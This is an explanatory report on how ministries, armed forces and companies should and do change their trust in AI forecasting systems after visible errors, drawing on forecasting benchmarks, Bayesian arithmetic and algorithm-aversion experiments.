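# How governments, armed forces and firms change their trust in AI forecasts after visible failures

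## What are AI forecasts used for, and why does trust in them matter?

An AI forecast is a probability that an AI system assigns to a future event, such as a 30% chance that a government falls by June or an 85% chance that a shipment arrives late. Weather offices and banks have computed such probabilities for decades with purpose-built models. Large language models (LLMs), the text systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast a wider range of events because they can take almost any question in plain words, search the news and return a probability within minutes. Ministries, military commands and companies now consult AI systems about what is likely to happen and what to do about it. Some of the systems' errors become public, and the people in charge then have to decide whether and how to keep using them.

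This report uses "elites" to mean the ministers, senior officials, commanders and executives whose decisions commit an institution, and the senior staff who advise them. A visible failure is an error that people outside the team using the system learn about and attribute to the system. This includes errors wrongly attributed to the system, because a minister has to answer for what the public believes went wrong, even if technical staff know the cause was different.

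### Forecasts, readings and recommendations

"AI advice" can mean a probability of a future event, an assessment of present facts, or a recommended action.

Analysts at the US National Security Agency use AI to sift large stores of data, work that can otherwise take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). The results describe present facts, and people can check them against the documents, though not always easily. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) ran small tests for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, using the sort of prompts an official might write. Changing the politician the briefing was for could reverse the chatbot's assessment of the evidence, even when the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer.

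Checking a probability is harder, since a single outcome almost never refutes one. Events with a 30% chance happen quite often. A recommended action is harder still to judge, because it combines a forecast with a view about which risks are worth taking. Marsh's example is the US tariffs of April 2025. Outside observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots offered the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits. He concedes that nobody can prove the formula came from a chatbot. The chatbots had also attached warnings, which a person would have had to choose to ignore.

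White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal, describes designs for military systems that forecast an event and act as soon as their confidence passes a set threshold, with no human decision in between. After a bad outcome, a commander has to work out whether the forecast was poor or the threshold was too low, because the remedies are different.

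### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system's forecasts or advice will be good enough to act on. Reliance is how often people follow the advice and how much weight they give it.

A transport officer might plan convoys using an AI forecast of road closures. If the forecast misses a closure and the trucks sit in a queue for six hours, she trusts it less, but she keeps relying on it because no other forecast reaches her before the trucks leave. If headquarters then replaces the system with a different product, she stops relying on the old forecast even though she has learned nothing new about it.

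Redbox, a chatbot that the UK government built for its own officials, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down. Marsh attributes this largely to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which had become free to many departments. Anyone who looked only at user numbers would have mistaken the decline for a collapse of trust.

### How to score a forecaster

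Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

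Good calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. Suppose 30% of a ministry's building projects finish late. One adviser says "30%" about every project. Her calibration is perfect and her Brier score is 0.21, but the minister can't tell which projects to worry about. Another adviser says 90% for a quarter of the projects and 10% for the rest, and in each group the share that finishes late matches his forecast. His Brier score is 0.09, and lower is better. He is a much better adviser, but he will sometimes look foolish, because one in ten of the projects he rates at 90% will finish on time, and each of those forecasts scores 0.81.

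A hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, is much less informative than a Brier score. Rhombus Power sells predictive AI to the US government. Its chief executive, Anshuman Roy, claimed that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions its Ambient product made in 2023 were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. That is a hit rate of 78%, but if many of the questions were like "will there be an incursion this week?", always answering "no" might have been right more often. The figure also omits the probabilities attached to the predictions, which are needed to assess calibration or calculate a Brier score.

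### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Two organisations publish running comparisons of AI systems with skilled people. One is the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His research popularised the word "superforecaster" for the small group of people whose predictions are reliably much better than average. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions about future events so that no system can look up the answers. The questions come from prediction markets and from databases of economic, financial and conflict statistics, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

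ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which coin-flipping scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. The formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier), with an adjustment for how hard the questions were. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) gave this autumn's standings. Superforecasters scored 68.9 (a Brier score of about 0.097), the best specialised AI systems 68.8, an ordinary human forecast 62.8, and LLMs without special tuning a little over 61. Harford points out that all these scores are closer to a coin-flipper's than to perfection.

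AI forecasting has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in autumn 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and a straight-line projection put parity in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the leader, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for and filters current material, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh the reasoning before it settles on a number.

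"Parity" should be read cautiously because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It therefore compares people and machines on different questions, using a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly makes this objection. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

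The other reason concerns the questions drawn from prediction markets, where forecasters see the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the leaderboard as of 11 August. Of its 527 forecasters, 442 had done worse than the price they were shown, and none had demonstrably beaten it once he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So parity on those questions means that both sides add little to a price that a general's staff could look up online, and most of a general's questions have no market.

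The other ongoing comparison avoids both problems. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", the same questions in the same season, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. Typical questions from spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The table shows how a team of the ten best bots did against the Pros, in points per question. Zero means a tie, and a negative number means the Pros did better.

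| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The Pros have still never lost a season, and four of the ten beat every individual bot. But the Pros' lead is now far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies, and has changed his mind since arguing a year earlier that LLMs could not match the best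 people.

The best AI systems are about as good as the best people at ordinary questions about world events. But the top scores belong to specialised systems, and the chatbot an official uses is more like the untuned LLMs, which score slightly below an ordinary human forecast in Harford's figures. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised ones and expects them to catch up with top humans by the end of the year.

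The second problem may last longer. Leaders mostly want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander, who had talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that when the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to still thought AI was weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions. He knew of no studies of how well AI answers truly causal questions, where the forecaster has to separate a policy's effect from the circumstances that produced the policy. The evidence for AI accuracy is therefore strongest on questions that bear only indirectly on the decision.

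### Who uses them

The broadest count of government uses of AI is in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It analysed 200 uses and found that 45% supported decision-making, sense-making or forecasting, while 57% automated or tailored services. A single project could count under several headings. The 45% is a share of projects, and many government AI projects never get past the pilot stage. The category also combines forecasts with assessments of current conditions. Still, the figure shows that advising officials is a common purpose of government AI.

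Official counts also miss a good deal of AI use. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister, as Marsh recounts. Both statements may be true if the ministry did not count his chatbot use as ministerial work. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants.

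Armed forces have spent large sums on prediction. The US Air Force made an award to Rhombus Power in September 2020 for a platform called Guardian, with $146 million committed out of a ceiling of $200 million, according to Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*. Guardian was meant to let planners predict how an investment in one capability would affect a whole programme and its budget, ExecutiveGov reported. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, a later investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, describes how retired generals and defence officials helped to sell the company's tools, and reports that the sales pitch did not always match the records. The money committed is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and may be a poor guide to trust. The US military has also used AI in combat. US Central Command ran Anthropic's Claude through the Maven targeting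 system during Operation Epic Fury, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

Companies that use AI forecasts are harder to count, partly because a firm that profits from a forecast has good reason to keep quiet about it. According to the OECD, governments are behind some private firms in adopting AI generally. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen specialise in AI forecasting, and Alexander notes that all three offer conditional forecasts, which would be useful to a manager weighing a decision.

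### What leaders might do after an error

One prediction is that leaders will drop such a system if it makes a mistake that reaches the newspapers. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the habit of choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. If institutions behave this way, we would expect them to let contracts lapse after a public error and give the work back to people. Replacing one AI product with another, as happened with Redbox, would not count as algorithm aversion.

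A rival prediction is that leaders will keep using AI forecasts much as before after a visible failure. This could happen because of automation bias, which means following an automated system's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or because nobody can run the workflow without the tool, whatever its users think of it. Some leaders may also already give the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm, a tendency called algorithm appreciation. One error might then barely reduce their confidence, and their reliance could keep growing.

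Leaders may instead keep the tool and add checks, such as a human sign-off, an audit or a second source. Such checks are a form of trust repair, the steps people take to restore trust after an error, which also include explanations and corrections. White wants commanders to set strict confidence thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and install automatic circuit-breakers before any fighting starts. This prediction is hard to test because an institution can easily announce a check without changing what it does. An officer required to review every output might spend ten minutes on each one or only two seconds, and at two seconds the institution is really carrying on as before.

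Leaders can make the mistake of abandoning AI forecasts that are better than the alternative, or of following ones that are worse. The harm from the first mistake depends on who replaces the machine. Few ministries have ready access to superforecasters, and Alexander says that hiring a team of them for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If the realistic substitute is an ordinary forecaster, Harford's figures imply that giving up one of the best specialised systems raises the Brier score from about 0.097 to about 0.138, roughly 40% more squared error. The second mistake is most likely where nobody has published a score, as with a vendor's private system or a chatbot's assessment of an untried policy. It can also spread unnoticed. Marsh warns that if many officials ask similar chatbots similar questions, the agreement among the answers can be mistaken for consensus.

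The worse adviser keeps producing forecasts that somebody can score, but a system that a ministry has switched off produces none, so a leader who was wrong to drop it may never find out. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, in which bad early experience makes people stop trying an option and they never gather the evidence that would correct their view. Algorithmic transference, the habit of judging other AI systems by the failure of one, adds to the damage. A ministry embarrassed by a chatbot's briefing could then reject an unrelated forecasting system with a good record.

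## How much should one visible error change trust?

A leader who drops an AI forecaster after one bad week may be panicking, or may have noticed something important. To judge which, we need some idea of how much the error should have changed a careful leader's trust.

The usual standard is Bayesian updating. A person starts with a degree of belief, say 80%, that a system is sound. When it makes an error, she considers whether a sound system or a poor one would be more likely to make it, and by how much, and shifts her belief accordingly. If a sound system would make the same error nearly as often as a poor one, her belief should hardly change, however embarrassing the error was.

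### Keeping a tally

Some outputs are either right or wrong, such as summaries of diplomatic cables, and an official can represent her belief about them as a tally. If her tally is 8 good summaries and 2 bad ones, she expects the next one to be good with a probability of 80%. One more bad summary lowers that to 8/11, or about 73%. Her colleague's tally is 80 good and 20 bad, so he also starts at 80%, but the same bad summary lowers his estimate only to 80/101, or about 79%. An early error should count for more, so a strong reaction to a new system's first mistake can be reasonable.

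The tally can include successes and failures that a person hasn't seen. Someone who has only read good test results might start as if she had seen 8 successes and 2 failures. A larger total would mean she holds the belief more firmly.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used the same kind of tally to predict how far 39 people would trust simulated surveillance drones, but they let a failure add a different amount to the tally than a success. For most participants, failures weighed more. In one of their illustrations, a failure weighs 50 and a success 20. Someone with those weights who watched a system that is right 90% of the time would eventually settle at a trust of about 78%, because 0.9 × 20 / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.78, and further experience wouldn't correct her. The harm failures do can be a good reason to fear them more than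 one values successes, but it should affect the decision about whether to act on the forecast without changing the estimate of how often the system is right.

### When a 90% forecast misses

A single outcome almost never refutes a probability forecast, so counting forecasts as right or wrong doesn't suit them. A miss is still evidence, and Bayes's rule shows how much it should change trust.

Suppose a minister thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI system is calibrated and a 20% chance that it is overconfident, meaning that events it gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time. The system then gives an event a 90% chance, and the event does not happen. Of 100 such systems, 80 would be calibrated, and 8 of those would miss. The other 20 would be overconfident, and 6 of those would miss. The minister's system is one of the 14 that missed, so the chance that it is calibrated has fallen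 from 80% to 8/14, or about 57%.

That is a big drop in her confidence that the system is calibrated, though it is still more likely than not to be. The miss should change few of her decisions, because she should have read a 90% forecast as 86% before it (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70) and should read one as about 81% now.

A quick way to do this calculation is to compare the two miss rates. The overconfident system is three times as likely to miss, so one miss lowers the odds that the system is calibrated from 4:1 to 4:3. A second miss would lower them to 4:9, a 31% chance. A hit raises the odds by less, because a calibrated system is only 9/7 times as likely as the overconfident one to get a 90% forecast right. It takes five hits to make up for one miss, so a leader who reacts more to misses than to hits may be updating correctly.

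How much a leader should trust a system after a miss depends heavily on how much she trusted it before. A minister who was 95% sure that the system was well calibrated should be 86% sure after the miss, and one who began at 50% should be at 25%. Studies of LLMs disagree about calibration, so they don't settle what the starting figure should be. The literature review in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Nel that frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven model versions on football matches and found no consistent bias in their probabilities. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) found four leading models underconfident, because their top picks came true more often than their probabilities implied. An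 80% starting belief is a reasonable guess for a recent model, but a leader would do better to have her staff score the system on her own kind of question.

A miss should also reduce trust more when the forecast was more extreme. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that the Princeton Election Consortium put the chance of a Clinton win at 99% before the election. Others said 98%. Suppose a 98% forecaster has the same 80% chance of being calibrated, and that if it is not, its "98%" events happen 85% of the time. An overconfident forecaster is then 7.5 times as likely to miss as a calibrated one, and one miss lowers the chance of calibration to about 35%. One person who had published a 98% forecast later concluded, in an article for the Center for Politics, that marketing such forecasts to the public is "at best a disservice".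 Part of that argument concerns harm to turnout, which is a separate matter. The conclusion would go too far as a judgment of accuracy, because the miss was strong evidence against the 98% models but fairly weak evidence against anyone who had said 75%.

Outcomes also accumulate slowly for the events leaders care about most. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, used generous assumptions to estimate how long a good forecaster takes to stand out. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who guesses at random. Separating a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from a rival with 85% would take 2,588 years. A ministry that requests a hundred forecasts a month can learn much faster, but only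 about the kind of question it asks that often.

### Errors that look stupid

The most publicized errors are often ones that no competent person would make. They deserve extra weight only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the system. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, by now a very old model, on 414 school mathematics problems. The model got 82% right, against 67% for people, and a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether the model would solve it. Failing an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign than failing a hard one, but participants still lowered their opinion of the model more when it failed easy ones. A second experiment showed parents mistaken answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that mostly answers well. All the answers were equally useless, but the odder ones reduced trust by 75% more.

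Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find this penalty. They showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams with one, three or five errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not significantly lower people's willingness to use the tool more than errors on hard ones did. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Somebody who took the displayed success rates at face value and only wanted to maximise winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, bids were too low after one error and fell too little as the number of errors rose to five. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so some of their wariness may have been doubt about their ability to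 do that well.

An odd error matters more when its cause would affect other outputs. If a system gives a dead president a 60% chance of re-election, it probably isn't receiving current news, and all its other outputs from that week are suspect.

### One model, many users

If forty agencies use the same model and it misses a coup, they have one piece of evidence between them and should not count their complaints as forty separate failures.

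Consulting several AI models gives limited protection against error, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested four models from four companies on the World Cup, and all four made the same top pick in 96 of the 104 matches. Each model got between 33 and 36 matches wrong, so all four must have been wrong on at least 25 of the same matches. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of three 2024 models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between any two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. At that level, averaging the three models gives about as much protection against error as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

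Spiro's figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models depend on one another. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can agree more than chance predicts just because some questions are hard for everyone. Spiro also measures every forecast against the same outcome, so two independent forecasters who both sensibly said 70% will be wrong by the same amount if the event doesn't happen. Spiro compares the figure with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Still, asking a second chatbot is a weak check on the first.

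Errors in a shared model also affect all its users at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look best to each institution separately and still leave everyone worse off, because the failures coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result. After such an error, a finance ministry might be right to keep trusting a model, while the government decides that fewer ministries should use the same one.

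### Old records and new models

The tally only works if the system stays the same, an assumption Guo and Yang list among the limits of their model. But AI companies replace their models often. One rough remedy is to shrink the old tally after each update, so that a failure by the new version lowers trust more. If an official decides that the old results should count for a tenth as much, her tally of 80 successes and 20 failures becomes 8 and 2, and the next failure lowers her trust to 73% instead of 79%.

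When a forecasting system is updated, its old failures should count for less, but so should its old successes. Vendors have an incentive to discount only the failures. AI forecasters have improved so quickly since 2025 that an old failure probably makes the current system look worse than it is, on average. But that average comes from the best systems, so it is weak evidence about the particular system a minister is using.

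### Rare disasters

An error rate counts every error equally, so it can understate the effect of a disaster on expected harm. Suppose a warning system has produced 900 good forecasts and 100 ordinary errors. Its users expect one disaster per 1,000 uses, about as confidently as if they had already seen one in 1,000 uses. If a disaster then happens, expected accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.9%, but the expected frequency of disasters doubles. If a disaster does as much harm as 5,000 ordinary errors, the expected harm from using the system nearly doubles too. A leader who then suspends the system for dangerous decisions but keeps it for routine ones is being consistent.

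Track records are of little help with rare events because they contain so few of them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds instead. The researchers ran the open-source version of the game SimCity 1,000 times from each of 30 starting points, counted how often various events followed, and asked 24 models to estimate the chances. On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, every model's forecasts were too high. The true probability averaged 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. These were games, and the researchers mostly ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. But on this evidence, false alarms are more typical than missed disasters. A missed disaster should therefore be more surprising, and so more worrying, from a system that usually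 overestimates rare dangers than from one that doesn't.

### Failures make the news

Newspapers report forecasts that went wrong but rarely those that went right, so a reported error can be weak evidence against a system. Suppose a sound system errs in 1% of its outputs and a poor one in 3%, officials use their system 10,000 times a year, and newspapers report one error in 50. The chance of at least one reported error that year is 87% for the sound system and more than 99% for the poor one. Someone who was 80% sure that the system was sound should therefore be 78% sure after learning that newspapers had reported an error. If she had instead found an error by checking one output chosen at random, she should be 57% sure.

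A count of failures is more useful than a single story, but only if readers also know how often the system was used. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but not how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. NHTSA warns that a company with more crashes may also run more vehicles over many more miles. IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, has asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage.

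People tend to look up a forecast only after something dramatic happens, which can make an alarmist look better than a good forecaster. Imagine 100 possible crises, of which five occur. One forecaster gave each of the 100 a 5% chance, which matched how often they occurred, and another gave each 60%. Over all 100, the first has a much better Brier score, about 0.05 against 0.35 (lower is better). On the five that made the news, the first scores 0.90 and the alarmist 0.16. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes this problem and warns that "skillful forecasts are bound to fail in the public eye". Forecasters who expect to be judged only after a catastrophe therefore have a reason to exaggerate the chance of one, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains with the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday.

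### Compared with whom?

Trust in a forecaster is only useful for choosing between it and an alternative, which also makes mistakes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. The overconfident system in the minister's sum, whose "90%" events happen 70% of the time, would have been better calibrated than the officials at that confidence level.

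The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, who were answering a survey quickly and without staff work. Most questions were about current facts, not future events. Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident. Other officials do better. Mandel and Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 real forecasts. A ministry therefore needs to score its own people on the same cases it gives the AI.

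An AI's error can mean much less when the alternative forecaster got the same case wrong. When Norway knocked Brazil out of the World Cup, all four models had backed Brazil, which was also the betting favourite. Over the tournament, the market picked the right result in 68.3% of matches, the same as the two best models, and its probabilities were only slightly better. A leader choosing between the models and the market would have learned almost nothing from the Brazil match. The miss would have counted for more if the human forecaster had got it right. People seem to allow for this to some extent. In the experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants lowered their trust further after an automation failure when they had succeeded at the task themselves, though the statistical support was marginal.

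### When a sharp fall makes sense

If someone starts out 80% sure that a system is sound, an error must be more than four times as likely from a poor system as from a sound one before they should conclude that the system is probably poor. If they start at 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely. A missed 90% forecast isn't strong enough evidence to meet either threshold, but a fabricated source can be. If a sound system fabricates a source in one briefing in 1,000 and a poor one does so in one in 50, a single fabrication lowers the probability that the system is sound from 80% to 17%.

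A sharp fall in trust is therefore reasonable after a forecast made with 98% or 99% confidence turns out wrong, or after a factual error that a sound system would almost never make. It is also reasonable when the system has a short record, because it is new or an update has made its old results out of date, or when a rival forecaster got the same cases right. One wrong forecast at 70% or 90% confidence after a long, good record is a poor reason to cut trust sharply. So is a news story that gives no idea how often people used the system, or an event that experts and betting markets also failed to predict.

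A leader who rightly loses trust in a system can still avoid the hot stove effect by having her staff keep scoring its forecasts without acting on them. She and her staff can also decide in advance how many misses are too many, much as bank regulators do for the models banks use to forecast their losses. Over 100 separate forecasts made with 90% confidence, a calibrated system should miss about 10 and the overconfident one about 30. A rule of investigating after 18 or more misses would wrongly flag the calibrated system about one time in 100, and would fail to flag the overconfident one less often than that.

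## Do people abandon algorithms after seeing them err?

Many people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it has just outperformed the person they turn to instead. The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that introduced the term. Later researchers have found the same reaction in some settings and no reaction in others, and one field study found the opposite among people choosing their insulin doses.

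### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people at a laboratory in the Wharton School, an American business school, played admissions officers. They read facts about real MBA students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's percentile in the class on a combined measure of grades, classmates' respect and career success. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data, and told participants that thoughtful analysts had put it together.

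The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the student's true percentile after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also learned the true percentile after each. A third did both, seeing its own forecast, the model's and the true percentile side by side. A control group had no practice. Each person then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. Everyone made their own forecasts for those students and earned $1 for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

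The other experiments varied this design. In the second, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers changed how participants were paid. In experiments 3a and 3b, people recruited online ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, using figures such as population and the number of major airports. They saw ten practice forecasts and then made one for money, earning $1 for a perfect forecast and 15 cents less for each place of error. The fourth experiment repeated the MBA task, but people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment.

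The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. In all four experiments that compared people who had seen the model make forecasts with people who had not, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it.

| Experiment | Task and human rival | Average error, model / human | Confidence in the model (1–5), control group / people who watched only the model | Fall in share choosing the model among people who saw both |
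|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (361 people) | MBA students, self | 22.1 / 26.6 percentiles | 3.04 / 2.49 | about 40 points |
| 2 (206) | MBA students, self | 22.6 / 28.6 percentiles | no comparison group | no comparison group |
| 3a (410) | Airline passengers, self | 4.5 / 8.9 ranks | 3.40 / 3.34 | about 13 points |
| 3b (1,036) | Airline passengers, self | 4.3 / 8.3 ranks | 3.75 / 3.34 | about 16 points |
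| 4 (354) | MBA students, stranger | 22.0 / 26.6 percentiles | 3.30 / 2.86 | about 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both forecasters perform with people who never saw the model perform. Its figures are derived from the test statistics published by Dietvorst and colleagues, assuming that between 30% and 70% of people chose the model overall.

Watching a human make forecasts did not significantly reduce the share of participants who chose the human, although the human made larger errors. Confidence in the human fell significantly only in the fourth experiment, from 3.11 to 2.79.

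People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. People who had watched it make errors were about equally confident in both, and most of them then chose the human.

Some details weaken the result a little. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better in practice. Among those 610, the fall in experiment 3a was no longer significant (p = 0.11), though it remained significant in the other three. The team ran the larger airline experiment partly because similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. The model's advantage was also hard to see in the MBA task, where it came within five percentiles about 18% of the time, against 14% for people. That is less than one extra success in 15 practice forecasts. But in the airline task the model's errors were half the size of people's, and those who had seen this still moved away from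 it.

People's confidence in their own forecasts also mattered. In the second experiment, participants who earned money for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than the others. The easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts but did not change their confidence in the model. A comparison between experiments also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. If that comparison is sound, aversion is stronger in people whom the algorithm might replace.

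### Why might an algorithm's errors count for more?

People may expect too much of machines. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2020 systematic review by Burton and colleagues that lists false expectations as one of five causes of algorithm aversion. The others are a lack of control, a poor fit with the way people think, weak incentives, and different ideas of what a rational decision is.

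In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and about 2, so much of the fall in trust after people saw the model's results corrected an overestimate. But people who then rated the model and themselves about equally mistakenly chose their own forecasts, which had twice the error. That choice lost them about 20 of the 49 cents they would have earned with the model.

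Disappointment is probably not the whole explanation. In experiment 3a, people who had watched the model rated its performance compared with their expectations at about 3 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Dietvorst and colleagues also tested the idea that people choose a human because only a human might get a forecast exactly right. But in every group, people thought the model was more likely than the human to be perfect. In the larger airline experiment, even among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

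Participants thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. This belief gives people a reason to forgive a human's error, because the human may not repeat it, and to treat a machine's error as permanent. The belief fits a fixed formula like the one in these experiments. It fits current AI systems less well because their makers often replace them, but users can't easily tell whether a replacement has fixed the fault they saw.

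Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed a different explanation, diminishing sensitivity to error, which their business school, Chicago Booth, has summarised. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels bigger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12. In their experiments, participants preferred a forecaster with a better chance of being nearly perfect, even if it was also more likely to miss badly and performed the same on average. Some paid extra for it.

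Suppose a model's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half. The model has the smaller average error, 4 against 4.5. But if people's annoyance equals the square root of the error, the model causes 2 units of annoyance every time and the person causes 1.5 on average.

The Brier score has the opposite shape, because squaring makes large misses count for more. The two measures can therefore rank advisers in opposite orders. For a type of event that happens 80% of the time, an adviser who always says 80% has a Brier score of 0.16, and one who always says 100% has a worse score of 0.20. But if annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the calibrated adviser causes 0.54 units of annoyance on average and the overconfident one only 0.20. If leaders react this way to probabilities, which is an extrapolation from Dietvorst and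 Bharti's work, they will tend to rely less and less on a well-calibrated AI system even without a scandal.

Dietvorst and Bharti also found that people chose their own predictions more often as a task became more uncertain, although the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. Even people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average did this, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. People in the airline experiments believed otherwise. The tasks may explain the difference, since passenger rankings are quite predictable and a model can get them exactly right fairly often. Whether a government will fall by June is much less predictable, so diminishing sensitivity should matter more there. But diminishing sensitivity can't explain why people would lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error.

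Another possible explanation is betrayal aversion, the dislike of being let down by someone or something one relied on, beyond the dislike of the loss itself. Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues discuss its role in algorithm use in *Till Tech Do Us Part*. In the 2015 experiments, seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it, and their loss of confidence accounted for only part of that drop. Betrayal aversion could explain the rest. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested more simply that a five-point confidence scale may not fully capture what people think of a model they have seen fail.

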